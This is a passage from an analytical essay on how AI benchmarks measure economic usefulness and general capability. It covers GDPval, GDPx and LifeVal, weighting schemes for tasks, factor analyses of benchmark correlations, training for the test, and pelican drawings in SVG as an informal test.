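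Mercor has a commercial interest in the result, because it supplies professionals to AI laboratories and benefits if the laboratories conclude that they need many more tests written by professionals. It also required other benchmarks to have at least 25 public tasks, but could include its own APEX benchmarks because it has access to the unpublished prompts. Neither fact makes the estimates wrong, and the academic researchers led by Wang also found large gaps. But the two studies are not fully independent, because Mercor borrowed the Wang team's labelling method.

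Estimates of a benchmark's coverage vary widely with the unit counted. Wan and colleagues, who present an alternative to GDPval, note that its 44 occupations are less than 5% of all US occupations. Wang and colleagues find that GDPval's 220 public tasks cover 47.8% of job families and 58.5% of work activities, the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks they analyzed.

Loose labels can also make coverage look better than it is. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns 452 benchmarks to 24 of O*NET's 41 general work activities. It lists 21 benchmarks under "Assisting and Caring for Others", including a machine translation test and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Neither measures whether a model can help care for anyone. Wang and colleagues used less than a tenth as many benchmarks but found that they covered 35 of the 41 activities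 (85.4%). Much of the difference probably comes from how the benchmarks were labelled.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers about the tasks they use AI for. They report that measures based on chat logs tend to classify too many conversations as generic activities that occur in many occupations. The same could easily happen when a model labels benchmarks, because a benchmark prompt often contains even less information about the job than a conversation does.

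O*NET is incomplete. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, describes TaskNet, a Stanford project in which researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and identified 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET. A benchmark could therefore cover every task in the database and still miss part of what these workers do.

Wan and colleagues tried to fill the gaps cheaply with a set of tests called EconEvals. They searched about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for requests that resemble work, but found at least 50 suitable requests for only 143 of O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities. For the rest, they had GPT-5-mini play workers in an interview and turned the results into prompts, which let them cover every occupation. They estimate that their prompts cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000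 for GDPval's.

Wan and colleagues tested whether invented prompts give the same results as real ones for 20 activities. The two sets of model rankings had an average correlation of 0.67, so they were similar but far from identical. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are of higher quality and closer to finished work. Their method covers a broader range of work but is less realistic.

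### What to weigh the work by

Even if every task had a test, someone would have to decide how much each task should count. Five kinds of weight are in use or under discussion, and they suit different people.

| Weight | Work that counts heavily | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| GDP share or total wages | Work on which the economy spends a lot | An economist estimating effects on output |
| Employment | Work that many people do, whatever they earn | A labour ministry planning training |
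| Working hours | Tasks that fill most of the day | A manager estimating time savings |
| Prices paid | Projects for which clients pay a lot | A firm that buys freelance work |
| Expected AI revenue | Work for which customers will pay for better models | An AI developer or investor |

GDPval uses GDP and wages only to choose which occupations to include. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so each has the same influence on the score, however many people it employs. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated each task's value by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage, but the win-or-tie rate doesn't use these values. If it did, GDPval's longest task, at 605 hours, would count as much as about 150 four-hour tasks at the same wage, and one project could easily decide a ranking.

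Weighting work by employment can give very different results from weighting it by total wages. Suppose an economy has a million clerks who earn $40,000 a year and 200,000 managers who earn $200,000. Each group earns $40 billion a year, so wages give clerical work and management equal weight, while employment gives clerical work five times as much. Neither method is a mistake, since total wages are closer to what employers spend and employment is closer to the number of people a change would affect.

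Working hours matter because a job can include many tasks that take little time. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of massage therapists. Earlier research had classified 44% of their tasks as exposed to AI, counting each supplemental task in O*NET as half a core task. But the paper estimates that the exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records, take up only 16% of therapists' working time.

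O*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes each time. The share of working time that goes to a task *t* is

fₜdₜ / Σ(fᵢdᵢ)

where f is how many times a day workers do a task, d is how long it takes each time, and the sum runs over all tasks in the occupation. Suppose someone answers 20 phone calls a day at 6 minutes each and spends the other 6 hours writing a report. Each task is half of the list. The calls make up 95% of what she does by frequency but only 25% of her time.

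To estimate the missing durations, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a language model to judge which of two tasks takes longer. They then calculated durations that fit these judgements and add up to a normal working day, and checked the results against data collected from workers in several occupations. With these weights, 11 of the 25 occupations that had seemed most exposed to AI dropped out of the top 25, and analytical jobs replaced some of the clerical ones. Mercor's figure of 90% relies on the same estimates, so any errors in how the language model compared tasks affect that figure too.

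One advantage of weighting work by price is that someone actually paid that price. The Remote Labor Index has such prices for its projects, but its automation rate counts every project equally. Weighting by price would bring that rate closer to the share of spending that AI could replace. But prices fall when work becomes easier to do. If AI reduces the price of a translation from $200 to $2, the translation gets a hundredth of its former weight, though it is just as useful to its readers. A benchmark that kept updating its prices would therefore give less and less weight to the work that AI had made cheaper.

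Kan and colleagues prefer to choose tasks by expected AI revenue, which they think will be concentrated in a few fields, and reject GDP shares and O*NET as a basis. Their benchmark, GDPx, built with help from 14 specialist companies, has 206 tasks in 11 domains: chip design, hardware design, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, law, quantitative trading, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI). Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%.

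Their argument is sensible for the stated purpose of tracking the progress of frontier models. If a better model makes no difference to most insurance work but a large difference to chip design, chip design is the better place to look for progress. But the weights depend on a forecast. If customers instead spend more on routine office work, GDPx will still measure the same abilities, but the reason for favouring them will be gone. Revenue measures what AI companies earn, not what their customers gain, and the two can differ greatly when competition makes models cheap.

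Almost every model scores zero on GDPx's finance and law tasks, so at present these tasks hardly affect which model comes first, however heavily they are weighted. Safety filters affect the ranking more. Some models block requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowers the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking without those domains. A buyer who needs help with cybersecurity should prefer the ranking that includes refusals, since a model that refuses is no use to her. For someone tracking ability, the refusals are what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that don't reflect what the test is supposed to measure.

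### How weights can reverse a ranking

A simple example shows how much can depend on the weights. Two models have the following scores out of 100:

| | Software | Management | Clerical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B | 60 | 65 | 60 |

A tester who cares mostly about software might use weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Model A then scores

0.8 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 50 = 81

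and model B scores 60.5. With weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which are closer to the needs of an ordinary office, model A falls to 50 and model B rises slightly to 62. Neither model has changed, and neither tester has made an error.

It helps to find the point at which the ranking changes. Let *w* be the weight of software, and let management and clerical work share the rest equally. Model A averages 45 on those two and model B averages 62.5, so model A leads when

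90w + 45(1 − w) > 60w + 62.5(1 − w)

which is true when *w* is greater than about 0.37. The real figures for computing lie on both sides of this point. With software at 39.7%, its share of benchmarking effort according to Wan and colleagues, model A would lead by 62.9 to 61.5. With software at 7.6%, the share of employment, model B would lead by 62.3 to 48.4. Someone who simply averaged all available benchmark tasks would choose model A, without ever having decided that software should matter that much.

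Weights cannot reverse a ranking if one model is better at everything. A model C with scores of 92, 70 and 65 would beat the other two under any weights. The weights would still affect the size of its lead, and so how fast AI seemed to be improving.

The evidence suggests that both situations occur among real models. Wan and colleagues compared ten models on 143 kinds of work activity and found that the rankings were generally similar across activities. One model had a clear lead in 37 activities, and in 35 of those it was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. However, the models ranged from small, cheap ones to much more capable ones, and large differences in ability make consistent rankings more likely.

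Almost any reasonable weights are good enough for a rough comparison of a strong model with a weak one, but among the newest models, the leader depends more on the kind of work. On GDPx, Opus 5.5 is best at chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading. Gemini 4 Carbon leads in biology and software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra leads in materials science and recursive self-improvement. GDPx has only 206 tasks across its 11 domains, so some of these leads may be due to chance. But a buyer choosing between the three has good reason to look at the results for her own field before the overall score.

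### Valuable work that nobody is paid for

All five kinds of weight leave out what people do for themselves and their families. In "How People Use ChatGPT" (2025), Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% in mid-2024 to more than 70% a year later. Their data cover consumer accounts but not the accounts that firms buy for their staff, so the share across all use of OpenAI's models is probably lower. Still, a benchmark that contains only paid work misses most consumer use of ChatGPT, one of the most popular AI products.

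Economists would count some of this use as production rather than leisure. In *AI, household time, and productivity*, Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026) explain the "third-party criterion", under which an activity is production if a person could in principle have someone else do it. Cooking dinner and filling in a tax return are production by this standard, but watching a film is not. Unpaid production rarely features in forecasts of AI's effects, and statistical agencies collect much less data on it than on market activity.

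Work can also move from one side of this boundary to the other. Suppose a woman stops paying an accountant $300 and does her tax return with a free chatbot. GDP falls by $300, although her return still gets done. A benchmark weighted by GDP would then give tax returns less weight because AI had become good at them. Similar shifts have distorted economic figures before. *Unpaid Work in the AI Age* (Coyle, 2026) describes how measured growth rose in countries such as Britain and the United States in the 1970s and 1980s partly because more married women took paid jobs, which the figures counted, unlike their work at home.

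How long people spend on a task is a poor guide to whether they want help with it. Coyle reports that Americans spend about six working days a year dealing with government bureaucracy, which is less than 1% of their waking hours. Yet in a study called ATLAS, government services and civic obligations were nearly 20 times more prominent in conversations with AI than in official data on how people spend their time. People may turn to AI more for confusing or unpleasant tasks than for long ones, since someone may spend hours a day playing with her children and not want to delegate it.

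OpenAI's *LifeVal*, a benchmark from November 2026, tests how well AI helps with everyday tasks such as finding childcare, managing money and completing government paperwork. The fullest description is 박's *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum. OpenAI started from two collections of time-use surveys, one American and one international, which record what people do during the day. It then asked a demographically representative sample of 3,995 people how much they would like a personal assistant's help with various tasks. The final benchmark has 169 tasks, including applying for food assistance in Texas and searching for a home in a particular Pennsylvania county.

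LifeVal adds another idea of value, how much people want help, but uses it only to choose tasks, not to weigh them. OpenAI averages several attempts at each task and then gives all 169 tasks equal weight. Finding a kindergarten, which a parent may do once or twice in her life, can count as much as buying groceries, which she may do every week. Equal weights are easy to explain, but weighting by frequency would favour buying groceries, and weighting by how much a mistake matters would favour finding a kindergarten.

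GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3%, and GPT-5.4 reached 73.0% three months later. Progress then slowed, with GPT-5.6 scoring 80.0% in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra 80.6% in September. With the longest reasoning setting, the two newer models scored 82.6% and 82.5%, but an attempt cost about $20 with GPT-6 Astra and less than $10 with GPT-5.6, so a lower price was worth more to users of these two models than the extra capability.

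These percentages are hard to interpret. As 박 points out, OpenAI has not explained how it calculates the "average reward" behind them, which may include partial credit, so a score of 80.6% need not mean that the model completes 80.6% of the tasks. OpenAI has also used LifeVal for a year to guide improvements to its models, so part of the gain may be specific to the kinds of task in LifeVal. *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026) lists three published results: 93.1% for finding a kindergarten, 98.0% for organising flood volunteers and 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes. All three are well above the average, so they give too favourable an impression of overall performance. Outsiders do not have the full set of tasks or the scoring code, so they cannot check the results or test other companies' models.

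### One construct or several

GDPval, GDPx and LifeVal are all meant to measure useful ability, but a model could improve on one without improving on the others. All three may still reflect a single ability to do useful things, just as thermometers of different designs all measure temperature. If the same models did well on every useful task, the choice of tasks would hardly matter, and a tester could treat the benchmarks as different ways of measuring that ability.

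But that would be an argument for a common ability in the models, not for a single kind of usefulness. Usefulness also depends on who needs the work, what it would otherwise cost and how often the need arises, so it is more like the cost of living than like temperature. Removing rent from a price index changes what the index measures, and no measurement could show that the remaining items have the "true" weights. Pensioners and students can face different inflation rates in the same year because they buy different things. Likewise, a law firm and a family can differ about which of two models is more useful.

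Economic usefulness is better treated as several constructs, including the wages of the work a model could do, the hours it could save, the revenue it could earn for its developer and the benefit to its users. Each is legitimate to measure, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. For example, a free chatbot that helps millions of people with their tax returns may benefit them greatly while earning its developer nothing.

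This affects how strong a requirement "economically useful" can be. A benchmark maker who accepts the requirement still has to say who the work is useful to, state the weights, and publish the scores for each kind of work so that others can apply their own weights. It would also help to report how much the weights can change before the ranking changes, as with the 37% in the example.

The same ambiguity affects OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires systems to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to occupations, tasks, hours or wages. If managers earn far more than clerks, a system that surpassed humans only at management could meet the definition when work is measured by wages but not when it is measured by hours. Wang and colleagues also found hardly any benchmark tasks for management.

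## Why tests unrelated to work can track general capability

Economic usefulness depends on who needs the work, so some researchers would rather measure an ability that many kinds of useful work draw on. They think of a test as a thermometer. The mercury looks nothing like the weather, but its height responds to temperature, which helps predict whether a lake will freeze. Similarly, a prompt can measure an ability without resembling anyone's job, as long as models with more of that ability give better answers.

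This argument depends on models having some ability broad enough to affect both paid work and tests unrelated to it. Researchers have looked for such an ability in thousands of models' test scores, and found a surprisingly strong tendency for models that do well on one test to do well on others. The reason for this is less clear, as is whether the pattern holds among models released at about the same time.

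### Testing for tasks and testing for abilities

The idea was familiar in AI research before large language models existed. Hernández-Orallo's lecture *AI Evaluation* (2014) starts from two definitions of the field. Marvin Minsky defined AI as getting machines to do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, while John McCarthy defined it as "making intelligent machines". Under Minsky's definition, testers only need to check whether the machine does the task well, which Hernández-Orallo calls task-oriented evaluation. This suits specialised systems such as chess programs or Mars rovers, but success at one task may reveal little about general intelligence, as early driverless cars showed.

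McCarthy's definition calls for ability-oriented evaluation. Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets its owner perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. An ability may be necessary for a task but not sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving. Tasks are instruments for measuring abilities, so a tester may choose any task that requires the ability. Hernández-Orallo thought this approach would suit assistants and household robots, which users adapt to jobs that the designers never saw. It also suits today's general-purpose models. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, adds that knowing a system's abilities helps predict what it will do outside controlled conditions.

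Hernández-Orallo also described a case that shows the risk of relying on such tests. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of about 100. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5. They had programmed it for types of question they had already seen, and they stressed that it was not intelligent. The program plainly lacked the other abilities that usually accompany such scores in people.

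*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) is the most prominent recent attempt to measure abilities instead of jobs. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. It tests ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. No employer would pay anyone to answer some of the questions, such as whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme.

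On Hendrycks and colleagues' measure of general capability, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 of 10 points for visual processing and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are not measuring economically valuable know-how and that their score does not directly predict automation. They separate general capability from economic value because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can earn billions. OpenAI, by contrast, defines AGI by its performance at economically valuable work.

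Someone still has to choose the abilities and decide how much each one counts, even without pricing the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits their definition with drawing on a long tradition of test construction and having a clear human reference group, but notes that it leaves open whether good answers to prompts are enough.

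A deeper problem is that the ten abilities come from studies of people. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ilić and Gignac tried in 2024 to sort the benchmark results of 591 models into abilities from the same theory, but could not find an acceptable statistical fit. The version that did fit had one general factor affecting every test and another for knowledge, reading and writing. The list may still be a sensible checklist of what people can do, but there is little evidence that models' abilities divide up the same way.

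### What two tests have in common

A simple equation shows when an odd test can stand in for a useful one. Suppose that a model's score on a test is

x = λg + s + e

where each term has a separate meaning:

- x is the score, in standard deviations above or below the average of the models compared.
- g is the model's general capability, which affects every test. It is also in standard deviations.
- λ, the loading, is how strongly this test responds to g.
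- s is the specific part, meaning whatever helps the model on this test but not on the others, such as knowing a file format or having practised similar questions.
- e is random error, which would be different if the model took the test again.

*AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts a single-factor model of this kind with one in which every benchmark measures a separate ability, so that all correlations between benchmarks are zero. Many leaderboards treat their columns as if they were uncorrelated in this way.

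To find the correlation between two tests, multiply their scores together and average over all models. If g, the specific parts and the errors are independent of one another, every product averages out to zero except λ₁g × λ₂g. Since g² averages 1, the correlation is

λ₁λ₂

If a set of logic puzzles has a loading of 0.8 on g and a set of price quotes has a loading of 0.9, their correlation is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. This calculation doesn't depend on what the tasks are about or whether anyone would pay for them. A puzzle with a high loading is a better indicator of g than a professional task with a low one.

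Nobody can observe g directly, but adding a third test lets us estimate the loadings. If the puzzles correlate at 0.72 with the quotes and at 0.56 with a translation test, and the quotes correlate at 0.63 with the translation test, then the squared loading of the puzzles is 0.72 × 0.56 / 0.63 = 0.64, which recovers the loading of 0.8. The method fails if the specific parts are related. For instance, when two tests require spreadsheets, part of their correlation comes from skill with spreadsheets, and the formula wrongly counts that part as g.

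The correlation also depends on which models are in the comparison. The figure of 0.72 assumes a wide range, from weak models to strong ones. Frontier models are much closer together. Suppose that the variance of g among them is a tenth as large, while the specific parts and errors vary as much as before. The correlation becomes

(0.72 × 0.1) / √((0.64 × 0.1 + 0.36) × (0.81 × 0.1 + 0.19)) ≈ 0.21

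The tests still depend on g exactly as they did before, but a buyer who used the puzzles to choose between the leading models would learn very little about which one writes better quotes. This is range restriction, which also complicates hiring tests and affects any pair of benchmarks, professional or not.

Combining tests helps, because their specific parts and errors partly cancel out. If v is the variance of g and m tests all have the loading λ, their average correlates with g at

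√(mλ²v / (mλ²v + 1 − λ²))

Among the frontier models in the example, v is 0.1. A single test with a loading of 0.8 correlates with g at only 0.39, but the average of ten such tests correlates with g at 0.80. A varied collection of odd tests could therefore be useful at the frontier even if no single test was.

### What the scores show

Epoch AI applies this reasoning on a large scale in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates a single capability number for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. Each model needs results on at least four benchmarks, which can differ between models. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are economically valuable, diverse and widely used, so the index combines work-related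 tests with others.

A single score for each model fits benchmark results well. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A rank correlation compares the order of the models and ignores the gaps between their scores. A mathematics test therefore predicts how models rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts how they rank on another mathematics test.

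The ECI is better for ranking models than for judging the distance between them. Epoch intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these intervals come from the statistical model's assumptions, as they do for IQ, and that a tendency to score well on benchmarks may be a distorted measure of capability. A steady rise in the index is therefore weak evidence that capability is growing steadily.

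Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for a single dimension rather than assuming one. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum accounted for about half of the variation, and its published weights were all positive and fairly similar. Balrog, which consists of games, had a weight of 0.27, close to the 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software. These figures are approximate because many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch filled the gaps using the scores of similar models.

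A second component was on the border of statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating software but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. One of Epoch's researchers recognised the pattern as "Claude" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's model. The component's largest weight was for The Agent Company, a benchmark that simulates work at a software firm. So even if general capability accounts for most of the differences between models, some of the remaining differences are related to work.

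Psychologists have known this kind of pattern since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the first component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation between people. Studies of language models have often found more:

- Burnell and colleagues (2023) examined 29 models and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, but needed three factors to describe them.
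- Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that one component accounted for about 80% of the variation among 77 models.
- Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 among their 591 models, with a general factor accounting for 66% of the variation.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75%. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

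These studies mostly covered exams, puzzles and coding problems. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) added benchmarks of work. It used scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026, and included the 96 model configurations (models with a particular reasoning setting) that had results on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks count as economic: GDPval, a set of command-line tasks, and two tests in which an agent uses software tools to serve a simulated customer. The other eight include graduate-level science questions, physics problems and instruction-following tests.

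All the benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The economic ones correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. Zhu applied a standard rule for deciding how many factors the data support and found only one, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. He also used the other eleven benchmarks to predict GDPval scores for models he had left out when fitting the formula, and the predictions accounted for 88% of the variation.

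This is the best available evidence that tests unrelated to paid work can track performance on professional tasks. However, the eleven benchmarks Zhu used to predict GDPval included the three other economic ones, and he did not try predicting it from the academic tests alone. His GDPval scores also come from Artificial Analysis, which uses an AI judge instead of OpenAI's human experts. Finally, the academic tests are closer to professional work than some other tests in use. Knowing graduate-level physics might well help a model with an engineer's report, so the result does not show that a drawing prompt would predict GDPval as well.

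Tests that look more like the job may still be slightly better predictors. Wan and colleagues compared how well their occupational benchmarks and generic ones predicted GDPval scores in the same occupations. The occupational benchmarks did better or equally well in most comparisons, though the study included only ten models.

### Models of the same age

Among primary school children, shoe size correlates with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Within one class, where children are about the same age, the correlation nearly disappears, so shoe size wouldn't help a teacher find the best reader. Release date could affect benchmarks the way age affects this correlation. Models from 2026 beat models from 2023 at nearly everything, so two benchmarks may rank models similarly even if they measure unrelated abilities that developers happened to improve over the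 same period. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

A tester can estimate how much correlation remains once date is taken into account. Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 with each other and at 0.70 with release date. The correlation between models of the same date is then roughly

(0.79 − 0.70²) / (1 − 0.70²) ≈ 0.59

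Zhu made a similar adjustment to his real data. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in his first factor. When he removed the trend over time from every benchmark, that factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. But the data still supported only one factor, and the economic benchmarks still did not separate from the rest. So the improvement of models over time does not fully explain the common pattern.

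Zhu did find hints of structure beyond a single factor. His rule supported only one factor, but when he extracted three, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. So did a test of broad knowledge, which suggests that this factor is not purely about work. The three factors also predicted economic scores slightly better than a simple average of the other benchmarks did, accounting for 81% of the variation instead of 77%. This advantage held for two linear methods but reversed for two others that fitted the data less well.

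Model size is another possible common cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of puzzles, including one on identifying the shape that a piece of SVG code draws. The average correlation between the sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after controlling for size. The thesis concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size.

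The thesis's results support a weaker conclusion. Size accounted for only 47% of the variation in the largest factor, and the correlation between different puzzles was still a considerable 0.48 among models of equal size. The largest factor's share of the common variation fell from 72% to 41% in the thesis's preferred analysis, which includes size, but it fell by the same amount when the analysis ignored size and only put the scores on a different scale. The thesis also predicted the best models' results on each set of puzzles. Predictions that drew on the other 18 sets had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from size alone, so scores on the other puzzles contained a lot of information that size did not.

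Size is also a different kind of explanation from date. If making a model larger improves it at nearly everything, size is one of the causes of general capability, and a test whose scores rise with size is working as intended. But a correlation due to size may not hold between two models of equal size.

The evidence about frontier models alone is limited. Krakauer divided models by period and analysed four benchmarks within each. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released since September 2024. Krakauer sees this as a sign that general capability is splitting into specialised abilities as developers build models for reasoning, but acknowledges that four models are far too few to confirm it. Range restriction could also explain the fall. If the newest models all do well on old benchmarks, g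 varies less among them and the correlations shrink, even if their abilities have not split.

### Why the scores move together

A statistical factor summarises correlations between test scores but does not explain them. Krakauer reviews theories of human intelligence that do not assume a single underlying ability. Each test may draw on many small mental processes, and two tests correlate because they share some of them. Or separate abilities may help each other develop, as reading helps people learn history. Language models' scores on different tests could correlate for either reason, or because developers train the models on much of the same text.

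Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" distinguishes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, each ability has to be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in the fact that Anthropic's effort to make its models good at coding did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics.

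Which explanation is right matters most for tests that nobody has prepared for. If the deep explanation is right, an odd new test should correlate with the others from the day it appears. If the contingent one is right, models might improve on every famous benchmark and stay bad at the new test until developers worked on it. High correlations among well-known benchmarks therefore don't prove that an unfamiliar prompt will track general capability.

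Epoch suggests checking this directly by finding an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on and seeing whether it correlates with the general dimension. This is hard because outsiders do not know what the training data contain, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model. Tests that the best models do badly on also tend to attract attention, so a collection of famous unusual tests would make models' abilities look more uneven than they are.

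### Training for the test

Developers know which benchmarks buyers and journalists look at, and they can train a model to do better on them. This training raises s in the equation and leaves g unchanged. At the extreme, the model sees the test questions and memorises the answers, but more often it practises on questions of the same type. The program that passed IQ tests was an extreme case, since its whole score came from the specific part.

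The equation also gives the size of an observer's error when a developer trains for a test. The best estimate of g from a single score is λx. If training raises s by one standard deviation on a test with a loading of 0.8, the observer's estimate of general capability rises by 0.8 standard deviations, although general capability has not changed. If the observer uses the average of ten such tests and the developer trained for only one, the estimate rises by about 0.12. Averaging no longer protects the estimate if the developer trains for all ten, which is a real risk for an index made of well-known benchmarks. Epoch lists this as a limitation of the ECI, and says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others.

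If every developer trains equally hard for a test, the ranking of models stays the same but progress looks faster than it is. If only some do, the ranking becomes wrong as well, and the test's loading on general capability falls because more of the variation in scores now comes from training. A good indicator of general capability can therefore become a worse one once it is famous and some developers train for it. Suppose that the specific part and the error originally have a combined variance of 0.36, and unequal training adds 0.64. The loading then falls from 0.80 to 0.62.

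Training for a test can change g. A model that practises difficult logic puzzles might learn to check its own reasoning, which would also help it with contracts and computer programs. A tester can check for this by using tests that the developer did not train for. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions or using similar but distinct ones, which exposes memorised answers. A model that has practised the general type of question would pass that check, so the tester also needs quite different tasks. If the puzzle score jumps and the model's other scores do not change, the likely explanation is practice.

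### What all models lack

Models can have very uneven abilities even when there is a strong general factor, because correlations only reflect differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a study did the same, memory would contribute nothing to any correlation. The analysis could still find one dominant factor, and scores on one test could still predict scores on another very well, even though all the models shared a weakness that would get an employee fired.

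Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. A model with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory would get an AGI score of 90%, yet it would be like a person with amnesia. They also describe ways of hiding such a gap, for example by putting all of a company's documents into the prompt because the model can't remember them from last week. This may work for a short test and fail on a month-long project, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

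### The same problems in professional tasks

Each of these objections also applies to professional-task benchmarks. Their scores rise with time too, and in Zhu's data, release timing and scale alone accounted for 46% of the variation in scores on the four economic benchmarks. A developer who cites a higher GDPval score as a sign of general progress relies on the same correlations as someone who cites a puzzle score.

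Professional tasks also require specific skills, such as making the spreadsheets and slides that held GPT-5 back on GDPval. Developers can train for these benchmarks just as they can for puzzles, and OpenAI did so with an experimental model on GDPval. Realism also doesn't reveal what every model lacks. If each task ends when the model hands over its files, the benchmark cannot detect that none of the models would remember the client the following week.

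The part of a score that is specific to the test, rather than due to general capability, matters more when the test resembles useful work. In Zhu's analysis, the version of Grok 4.3 without extended reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than its other scores predicted. Someone judging the model's general capability should discount most of that surplus, but a firm that needs reports and spreadsheets should count it, because the firm would be paying for skill at those tasks.

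## Tests without practical use: a drawing prompt, puzzles and games

Simon Willison began asking AI models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as a joke about how hard it is to compare them. To his surprise, for about a year the models that drew better pelicans also tended to be better overall. By 2026 this was largely no longer true. Puzzles and games have also worked as tests for a time and then stopped separating the best models.

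### Drawing in code

In a 2025 talk, Willison counted 30 significant model releases in six months and said he found benchmark figures and leaderboards increasingly unsatisfying. He wanted results he could look at and compare for himself. He asked models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle because, as he explained in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026), pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, and pelicans can't ride bicycles.

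The model has to draw with numbers and without seeing the result. Suppose it starts with the rear wheel, a circle of radius 50 whose centre is 100 units from the left edge and 200 from the top. The front wheel needs the same radius and height, perhaps 200 units further right. Some of the frame's lines must end exactly at the centres of the wheels. The bird's legs have to reach from the body on the saddle to the pedals, so if the model moves the saddle, it has to recalculate the legs. Shapes that come later in an SVG file cover earlier ones, so the far leg must come before the frame and the near leg after it. Models that get this order wrong draw both legs on the same side of the bicycle.

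The drawings could therefore measure spatial planning in code, the ability to keep many positions consistent without seeing them. This may involve more than arithmetic. Willison described Anthropic's research on "features", or patterns of activity inside a model. One feature that responds to the eyes in a face made of typed characters also responds to eyes in SVG code and in ordinary prose. The model apparently connects the code with the thing it depicts, which is one reason skill at these drawings might accompany other abilities.

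### How the drawings changed

By late November 2026, Willison's blog had 163 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”. His descriptions give a rough history of the drawings.

| Date | Model | What Willison saw |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two circles joined by a triangle, and a grey oval with a beak like a banana |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | A good beak and feet on the pedals, but a badly shaped bicycle |
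| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | A really good drawing, with a fish in the bicycle's basket |
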